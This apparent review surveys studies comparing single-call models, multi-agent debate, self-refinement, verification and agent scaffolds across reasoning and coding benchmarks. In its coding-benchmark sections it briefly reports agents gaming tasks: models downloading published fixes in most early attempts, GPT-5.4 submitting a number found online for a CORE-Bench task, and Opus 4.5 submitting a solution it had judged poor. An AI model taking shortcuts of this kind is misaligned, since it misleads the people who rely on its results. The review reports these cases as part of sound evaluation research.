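*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested larger reasoning models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. It compared a single call to a model with several agents running on the same model. Both setups had the same total budget of thinking tokens, which count intermediate reasoning but not the prompt or final answer.

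They tested five multi-agent arrangements. In the sequential one, a planner divides the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and a final call combines the results. In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table shows average accuracy across four models and both benchmarks for three of the arrangements:

| Thinking budget | Single call | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
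|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 tokens | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 tokens | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 tokens | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single call scored highest at budgets of 500 tokens or more, but debate and the ensemble nearly matched it at the largest budgets. The single call was also a weaker baseline than a majority vote, since it produced only one answer.

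The single call's lead over the sequential agents is too large to be chance. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a 1,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right with the single call but wrong with the sequential agents, and 72 the other way around. The lead was 4.4 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 1.2. For Qwen3-30B, it was 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.1.

The budgets were upper limits, and the methods did not use them equally. Gemini Flash's sequential agents scored lower than the single call despite writing about twice as many visible thinking tokens. On the 124 questions that only the single call got right, the agents often explored too many people and places. In 23 of these cases, they found the right answer in their reasoning but gave a different one.

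Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality from information theory. If C is everything a single model can read, M is the messages that agents derive from it, and Y is the correct answer, then

**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Rewriting the context as messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. However, the inequality compares ideal readers, who extract everything useful from what they see. A real model may do better with a short message that contains less information but is easier to use.

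This suggests that several agents should help when one model struggles to use its context, and Tran and Kiela found some support for that. They replaced a share of the context's tokens with blanks or random words. The single call did better when they replaced 30%, but the sequential agents did better at 70%. The single call stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, so a noisy context alone was not enough to give the agents an advantage.

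Multiple agents also helped at the 100-token budget, where a model has almost no room to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on FRAMES rose from 36.8% with a single call to 65.4% with sequential agents. The count of Gemini's thinking tokens is only approximate, so some of that gain may come from reasoning beyond the budget.

The most interesting case for multiple agents is debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, which led the single call by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens upwards, although the intervals overlap. Asking the single model to consider possible ambiguities before answering removed part of this lead. At 2,000 tokens, the single model scored 44.9% with that prompt, and debate scored 44.8%.

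Hu and colleagues also compared debate with voting, giving each method up to 960 output tokens. Debate scored highest in only one of four combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, it reached 43.7%, compared with 40.3% for a three-sample vote, but used several times as many tokens. With the same model on GSM8K, debate scored 60.7% and the vote 83.3%.

Debate's gain on MuSiQue came from the 74 questions on which the three samples all gave different answers, where it corrected 16 wrong answers and made two right ones wrong. On the other questions, it spoiled slightly more answers than it fixed. Drawing more samples for the 74 questions would have been a fairer comparison, because voting can't choose between three answers with one vote each.

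### Do larger models gain from checking themselves?

Rewriting does become less costly as models improve. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, gave voting, self-refinement and debate up to 16 model outputs per question. On MATH-500 they found:

| Backbone | Majority vote | Self-refinement | Debate, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 46.4% | 59.1% |
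| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 59.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 71.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 75.1% | 79.2% |

Self-refinement trailed the vote by 14.1 points with the smallest model and by 4.7 with GPT-4o. It rarely changed an answer, which fits the exact ties in Mirzaei's results. Debate scored much closer to the vote, partly because its first round is a set of independent samples.

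On the harder AIME problems, debate's best configuration beat the vote by 1 to 2 points for the three smallest models. The benchmark has 60 problems, so this is about one problem per model, and choosing the best of three configurations biases the comparison in debate's favor. With GPT-4o, the vote led by 3.4 points. But unlike a vote, debate can recover a right answer that only one of four agents started with. The Qwen2.5-3B agents did so 64% of the time.

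Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report much better results for refinement in larger models. They compared three, six or nine independent chains with the same number of successive steps, each building on the previous ones. Refinement did better in 43 of 45 settings across five open models. The largest gap was with Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six refinement steps scored 76.7% and six independent chains scored 30.0%.

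A limit of 4,096 tokens per chain probably explains much of this. GPT-OSS-120B scored 53.3% on AIME 2025 with a six-chain vote here, but 91.8% with a single call in experiments by Fu and colleagues. The two studies may have used different reasoning settings, but such a large difference suggests the limit cut many chains short. Refinement can continue unfinished work in the next step, so it effectively allows one chain of up to 24,576 tokens. A fairer baseline could divide the same total among fewer, longer chains. The result is still useful for anyone whose software has a short output limit, because continuing an unfinished solution is then better than starting another.

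Some new papers still compare methods at equal numbers of samples, without counting the extra calls. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) refined eight solutions through four rounds of continuation, criticism and correction before taking a vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 29.4% for a plain eight-sample vote. But refinement took 104 calls, compared with eight for the plain vote, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets weren't equal.

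Yang's team reached 60.5% on the same benchmark with a 16-sample vote from a Qwen2.5-1.5B model, although the prompt or model variant may have differed. Removing the critique step lowered the refinement result by only 2.4 points, to 55.6%.

Verification has a similar hidden cost. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured it with the formula

**cost = S(1 + λV)**

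where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of written checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With 32 checks, each twice as long as a solution, every candidate costs as much as 65 plain samples.

In one study, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to check solutions to MATH problems. Verification matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but when the compute for checking was included, it needed eight times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority. The same general pattern held for a 70B model without special training and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Self-checking can therefore be worthwhile at very large compute budgets, once extra votes have stopped helping.

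The most direct recent test is Ma and Zhang's *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026). Using three open reasoning models and 150 competition problems, they examined when further work by the same model should replace the answer that won a 16-sample vote. The winning answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge of those samples could have fixed fewer than half the errors.

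They then generated eight more responses and replaced the winner if enough of them agreed on another answer, testing thresholds from five to eight. This extra reasoning added 0 to 0.7 points, depending on the threshold. When the model instead wrote eight Python programs and a computer ran them, the gain was 1.7 to 2.6 points. In a separate evaluation, having the model verify the leading candidates under a strict agreement rule added about 0.1 points.

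Running the programs seems to matter more than writing them. Ma and Zhang also had GPT-OSS-20B predict what its programs would output instead of running them. With the same programs and agreement rule, running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never changed an answer. The gain came from only five distinct questions, so its size is uncertain.

Self-checking had one small success on GPQA Diamond. An 8B reasoning model was given the leading answers and wrote new solutions. It replaced the voted answer only when the new solutions all agreed on a different one. Across 792 votes on 198 questions, it made 13 replacements, all correct, for a gain of about 1.6 points without accounting for the extra tokens.

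## Three scaffolds around five models on GAIA

Most of the studies so far compared a scaffold with a baseline on one model at a time. Testing whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model requires running the same scaffolds on several models. Starace (2026) did this with three scaffolds and five models in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

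Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but the lowest-scoring scaffold also had different tools. Opus's scores differed by only 1 to 4 points between the two scaffolds with the same tools. Switching between those two affected Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, the most.

### The experiment

The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, with the default prompt and tools of a public evaluation package.
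- Planner-actor-rater, loosely modelled on METR's Triframe. The planner writes a short plan without using tools. The actor follows it with tools and submits an answer. The rater then accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, and the cycle repeats.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a detailed plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out. Nothing reviews the answer.

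The same backbone played every role. The rater had no access to the correct answer, so the scaffold had no oracle feedback.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each combination attempted 139 questions from GAIA's public validation set three times. Of these questions, 53 were at Level 1, the easiest, and 86 were at Level 2. That made 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished without a software error. Counting the others as wrong, the scores were:

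| Backbone | Level 1: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
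| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Reasoning mode was off for every model. Starace had planned to use it, but pilot runs showed that its cost varied unpredictably between providers. A written plan may help more when the model has no other chance to think before acting, so these results may not hold with reasoning on.

Starace calculated the intervals with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole questions and so keeps the three attempts at each one together. Each of the 5,000 rounds used the same questions for all three scaffolds, and each interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

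Even with this method, three equally good scaffolds would still show a positive scaffold gap by chance, because the gap is the highest score minus the lowest and can never be negative. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, the interval for the gap runs from 1.9 to 13.2 points, which Starace reads as narrowly excluding zero. The interval for the difference between the two scaffolds that produce this gap, ReAct and planner-then-executor, runs from −1.6 to +13.2 points, so the evidence for any difference is weak.

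### A gap of 28 points or 14

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's web-fetching tool began returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read. The fault ended 314 runs. All of them used Claude models with one of the two structured scaffolds, probably because ReAct browsed the web with a different tool. Starace calculated the gaps both with these runs counted as wrong and with them dropped:

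| Backbone | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs dropped | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The 28-point figure is for Opus at Level 2, excluding the runs that the fault ended. Across all runs, Opus answered correctly in 144 of 258 with ReAct and 180 of 258 with planner-actor-rater, a difference of 14.0 points. The fault ended 43 of the planner-actor-rater runs. Excluding them raises the planner-actor-rater score to 180 of 215, or 83.7%, and the difference to 27.9 points.

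Counting all 43 runs as wrong understates the scaffold's accuracy, because some of them would probably have succeeded. But dropping them may overstate it, because long runs are more common on hard questions and the error occurred in long runs, when the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's context to save space. ReAct's runs on the same questions would still count toward its average.

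The true gap must be between 14.0 points, if all 43 runs would have failed, and 30.6 points, if all would have succeeded. If those runs had succeeded as often as ReAct's did, the gap would be about 23 points. A comparison of first attempts would be almost unaffected by the faults, since only five of the 314 occurred in them and none of those five involved Opus, but Starace does not report accuracy by attempt.

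At Level 1, excluding the faulty runs shrinks Opus's gap from 12.6 points to 2.9. ReAct led when all runs were counted, mainly because the fault lowered the other two scaffolds' scores.

### Different tools for ReAct

The larger problem is that ReAct had different tools. All three scaffolds could run shell commands and Python. ReAct also had a web browser that it operated page by page, while the structured scaffolds had a text editor and a web search tool. The search tool used the model provider's search service where possible. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

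This difference could be large on a benchmark that relies on web research. ReAct made an average of 22.0 tool calls per run at Level 2, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. A browser may need several calls to find what a search returns in one. The answers to the validation questions are also public, so a model could have memorised them or found them online, and a better search tool would make them easier to find.

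Only the two structured scaffolds had the same tools. The appendix gives the difference between them at Level 2, in percentage points with 95% intervals. A positive number means planner-actor-rater did better.

| Backbone | All runs | Faulty runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +20.2 (11.6 to 28.7) | +26.2 (16.8 to 35.8) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +2.3 (−4.7 to 9.7) | +3.5 (−4.3 to 11.6) |
| Opus 4.7 | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.5) | +1.3 (−3.5 to 6.6) |
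| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

Haiku did much better with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini did better with planner-then-executor. The other three models showed no clear difference. At Level 1, only Haiku showed a clear difference, of 23 to 25 points.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop's structure, because the prompts and token use also differed. The actor's prompt gave detailed rules for formatting the answer, and the rater checked the format, while the executor's prompt had only a short formatting instruction. GAIA's scorer compares the submitted answer with a fixed one, so some of Haiku's losses could be formatting errors. Haiku used about 601,000 tokens per Level 2 run with planner-actor-rater and 294,000 with planner-then-executor, counting text reread from the cache.

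The structured scaffolds generally used no more tokens than ReAct, so extra tokens do not explain their lead over it. Dollar costs differed more than token counts. Opus used about 314,000 tokens per Level 2 run with both ReAct and planner-actor-rater, but planner-actor-rater cost nearly twice as much because fewer of its tokens came from the cache. The study has no equal-cost baseline. Starace could easily have approximated one with a majority vote over ReAct's three attempts, but scored each attempt separately.

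*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also reports an effect that came from something other than the loop. A scaffold that split up the input made the six models in the study appear less safe on safety benchmarks. According to Starace, the scaffold effects were small when the question format stayed the same.

### Testing for an interaction

A scaffold-by-model interaction means the effect of changing the scaffold differs between models. At Level 2, with all runs counted, switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 20.2 points and raised Gemini's by 10.9, an interaction of 31.1 points.

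Starace tested for interactions across all the models with a logistic regression:

**log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + scaffold + model + level + question + scaffold × model**

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and the question term accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. The left side, called the log-odds, accounts for the limited room for improvement near 100%. The same change in log-odds raises a score from 50% to 60% or from 90% to 93%.

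The test compares the regression's fit with and without the last term, which adds (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 parameters for three scaffolds and five models. The test statistic is twice the improvement in the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the regression fits the data. If there were no interaction, the statistic would average about 8 and exceed 15.5 5% of the time. It was 83.0 with all runs and 122.2 without the faulty runs.

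The p-values are probably too small, because the regression treats repeated attempts at a question by the same model and scaffold as independent after adjusting for the question's difficulty. But the bootstrap keeps those attempts together and still shows clear effects in opposite directions for Haiku and Gemini, so the interaction is very likely real.

This result does not mean that the effects follow a model's capability. With all runs counted, only two of the eight interaction terms differ clearly from zero. Switching from ReAct to planner-then-executor helped Gemini more than it helped Opus, and it helped Haiku less than Opus.

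Detecting an interaction between model and scaffold takes a lot of data. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models with five scaffolds on compliance with banking rules, using 156 cases per combination. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when the scaffold included a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Even so, the overall interaction test gave only p = 0.07.

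### The four predictions

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one model has a scaffold gap of 10 points or more at Level 1 | Supported by Haiku's gap of 23 to 25 points |
| The three frontier models have smaller gaps than the weaker ones | True at Level 1 with faulty runs dropped, but not at Level 2 |
| Planner-actor-rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Partly supported: clear gains at Level 2 for Claude models only |
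| Planner-then-executor has a larger advantage on questions with attached documents | Not supported |

The first result does not depend on ReAct's tools, because Haiku's scores under the two structured scaffolds differed by just as much. The third result does depend on those tools. With all runs counted, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct at Level 2 by 11.2 points for Haiku and 14.0 for Opus. Its 9.7-point lead for Sonnet became clear only when the faulty runs were dropped. Its leads of 5.8 points for Gemini and 1.6 for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

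The test of the fourth prediction was weak. Only 16 questions came with documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 with ReAct answered all the Level 2 questions in that group correctly, so planning could not raise their scores there. One of the ten combinations of model and level supported the prediction, but that result disappeared when Starace dropped the faulty runs.

### Costs and recovery from errors

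At Level 2, Gemini with planner-then-executor had the lowest cost per correct answer, $0.23, and the highest accuracy. Sonnet with planner-actor-rater had the highest cost per correct answer, $1.20, or $0.97 with the faulty runs excluded. ReAct gave the lowest cost per correct answer for Sonnet and Opus, and planner-then-executor did for the other three models. These figures are estimates from logged token counts and omit some of the providers' search costs.

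Cost per correct answer can make a poor scaffold look economical. Planner-then-executor was Haiku's cheapest scaffold by this measure, at $0.52, but it answered only 22.5% of the questions correctly. The cost of each additional correct answer is often more useful. For Opus at Level 2, planner-actor-rater produced 36 more correct answers than ReAct for an extra $73. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $2, while ReAct's correct answers cost $0.57 on average.

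Starace also measured recovery, the share of runs with at least one tool error that still ended correctly. At Level 2, the average across models was 38% for ReAct, 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. But the planner-actor-rater average includes a 100% rate for Haiku from a single run, and it leaves out Gemini, which had no tool errors with that scaffold.

Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 each had at least 13 runs with errors under every scaffold. Averaging only these three models gives 40%, 43% and 57%, and the rater's apparent benefit mostly disappears. Planner-then-executor still has the highest average, but Sonnet and Opus together had only 30 runs with errors under it.

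### Do scaffold gaps shrink as models improve?

Starace concludes that the gaps between scaffolds do not necessarily shrink with stronger models, and that within the Claude family they can grow on harder questions. This conclusion rests on the Level 2 gaps, which are 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus after faulty runs are dropped. But between the two scaffolds with matching tools, the gaps are 26, 4 and 1 points. The stronger Claude models therefore depended much less on which structured scaffold they used, and their large gaps came from ReAct's low scores.

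Opus may have used ReAct's browser poorly. It made 12.9 tool calls per Level 2 run, the fewest of the five models, and scored only 3.5 points higher than Sonnet. The ranking of the Claude models by their gain over ReAct is also uncertain, because in log-odds Sonnet gained as much from planner-actor-rater as Opus did.

The matched contrast does not establish the opposite rule either. Gemini was one of the strongest models in the study, and its score still changed by 11 points. Haiku's large gap could reflect one unsuitable scaffold rather than a general weakness of small models.

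There seems to be no direct replication on GAIA, and studies of other tasks disagree. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Some of this correlation is built in, because a scaffold that fails with one model lowers that model's average and widens its spread. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 65.1 with one scaffold and 25.9 with another. Without Qwen, the correlation was −0.67. Strong models remained sensitive by a stricter measure, the share of tasks completed fully. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, that share varied by 9 points across scaffolds.

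Two other studies found opposite results for Claude and GLM models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test of long sequences of coding requests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within 5 points of their baseline scores with two of three alternative scaffolds, while GLM-5.3-Flash lost up to 29 points. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 69.8% to 92.3% across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point.

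Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal command-line scaffold with a more elaborate one on ten open models, also with reasoning off. On bug fixing, the elaborate scaffold's advantage was smaller for stronger models, but on more open-ended software tasks, the stronger models were the ones that benefited.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. It shows that a model may be able to perform every step of a procedure but unable to compute the result in a single call. A scaffold can then get the result by running the steps in turn. A larger model or a longer chain of thought may remove the need for the scaffold, but a harder task can make it necessary again.

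However, more structure does not always help strong models on hard tasks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that strong models often did worse at machine-learning engineering with search trees or a separate planner and executor than with a plain coding agent.

Whether scaffolds appear to matter more or less as models grow can also depend on the measure. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five scaffolds on four small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The best scaffold's lead over its closest rival fell from 46 points with the smallest model to 7 with the largest, but the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 65 points with the smallest and 78 with the largest.

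Wang and Huang conclude that a convincing test needs scaffolds that do not fail at every model size, tasks that the strongest model has not mastered, and either several model families at each size or a comparison within one family. Starace's three Claude models allow a comparison within one family. But the strongest models all score around 80% to 85% on Level 1, which leaves little room for gaps, and the Level 2 comparison with ReAct would need to be rerun with the same tools.

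## Commercial coding agents against simple loops

Companies that sell coding agents put far more work into their scaffolds than researchers usually do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the two dominant commercial ones. Claude Code takes the model through phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification. Codex originally let the model organise its own work but now has a planning mode and specialised subagents, which are further copies of the model that handle part of a task.

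Commercial coding agents running their own company's models have seldom scored much higher than a simple loop with good tools and the same model. The clearest exceptions involve OpenAI models, on a hard bug-fixing benchmark and on a test of reproducing scientific results. Part of such a gap can come from the company training its model to use its own scaffold.

### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. The measure was the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

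**p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)**

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon.

METR then recalculated the horizons on many bootstrap resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, so neither was clearly ahead. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

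The test is better evidence against a large advantage than against a small one, because time horizons are imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

Codex is also closer to a plain loop than Triframe is. It takes one action at a time, with a better file-editing tool and a much longer prompt, so the GPT-5 test compared a fairly simple product with a more elaborate research scaffold. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so each comparison used the stronger of METR's two scaffolds for that model.

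Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Opus's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

METR lists other limitations. GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might suit Codex better, although METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon. The software connecting the products to the tests was rough, and prompts that discouraged giving up early might have helped. On the other hand, METR looked for technical faults in tasks where the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds and corrected the scoring errors it found, which could only help the products.

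The products are also designed to work with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. A user might have caught this, so the products could be more useful in ordinary work than they were in METR's test.

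### One model in several scaffolds on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code and 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold. The Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run $169 before any discount for cached input, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, so higher spending does not explain the gap. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also did better in Claude Code, by 14 and 18 points, but Opus 4.1 did about 9 points worse.

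The benchmark itself was faulty. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. They corrected the benchmark, added ten tasks and ran three models again on the resulting 39:

| Backbone | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Its maker's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
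| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to 8 points (three tasks). Faulty tasks probably caused much of the original gap, although the new tasks may also have suited CORE-Agent better. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent led by three tasks. Both Opus models used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent, so these comparisons do not isolate the scaffold's effect.

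GPT-5.4 is the cleaner comparison because it ran at medium effort in both Codex and CORE-Agent. It solved 37 tasks in Codex and 20 in CORE-Agent, a gap too large to be due to chance.

Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs to explain this gap. GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from an image of a chart in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex, where it usually read the program's text output. Reading a chart worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code.

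How agents repaired broken code also mattered. Across all the runs, attempts that targeted the specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests it didn't arise only because agents rewrote code more often on harder tasks. Codex runs targeted the specific fault 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent runs did so 49% of the time.

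Some of CORE-Agent's failures began with a setup defect. In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. When Opus 4.6 encountered a similar fault, it recreated the links and solved the task.

For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task had at least one scaffold that solved it, and Nadgir and colleagues infer that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. But counting a task as solved when any of several runs solves it would raise the score even if all the runs used the same scaffold.

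### Bug-fixing benchmarks

Epoch AI found that SWE-bench Verified scores differed between scaffolds by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Older models had also shown gaps. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a result in which GPT-4o's score rose from 23% to 33.2% when it moved from one research scaffold to another. They warn that some scaffolds raise their scores by generating several solutions and selecting the best. In their own runs, some models often failed to call the scaffold's tools correctly.

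Simple loops also vary in quality. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores rose significantly in February 2026 after a major upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits. The current loop still takes one action at a time, but it has both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool.

Commercial coding agents now have almost no room to outscore a simple loop on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop whose only tool is a command line.

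Codex did show an advantage on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety compared it with Terminus-2, another loop with only a command line, in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*:

| Backbone | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

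An unpaired standard error for these differences is about 2.6 points, so the gains are clear for the two small models but not for GPT-5.4. CAIS found a gap of 25% for the older GPT-5, in contrast to METR's result for the same model, perhaps because Terminus-2 is a more limited baseline than Triframe. Claude models did not seem to score lower in Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% there, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

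### Tests on newer models

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most direct recent test of a product against a minimal loop. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code and 37 in one run with mini-SWE-agent. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code led by 2 points, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Averaged over four models, its lead on the larger task set was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

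Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its shell, or using a year-old release each changed Opus 5's score on the hardest tasks by at most one task. Strong models seem able to work around missing tools on this benchmark.

One larger gap was with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. This was because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. That ended 34 OpenCode attempts, 33 of which failed.

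Liu and Han also had to block internet access, because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Otherwise, a scaffold with a better web tool could have looked better at programming only because it made cheating easier.

Commercial agents can cost more than simple loops even when they score the same. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. This raised the cost per task by about 8% with Opus 5.5, but with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about twice as much as mini-SWE-agent.

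Much larger differences in token use may be counting errors. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent. But the paper's figures imply that Goose processed only about 750 tokens per step with one of the models, which is too few for a loop that resends its history. Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the resent tokens.

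Scaffolds also made little difference in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers slowed down systems made of several communicating services and asked agents to restore their speed. They ran each of three models in OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code on 65 tasks, three times per task, for a total of 1,755 runs. They scored each agent by the share of the lost speed it recovered.

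The study compared three elaborate scaffolds, none of them a minimal loop. The best model beat the worst by 12.7 points when averaged over scaffolds, while the largest gap between scaffolds was 3.3 points when averaged over models (p = 0.13). Adding a single tool may matter more than the choice of scaffold. When the researchers gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a profiler, which measures where a system spends its time, its score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, though they ran this version only once.

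### When the model has trained in the scaffold

A model whose weights stay fixed during a test may still have trained inside one of the scaffolds. That training can teach it the scaffold's tool names, file-editing format and way of dividing up work. The model then scores higher in that scaffold partly because of practice, and a model without that practice would not get the same benefit.

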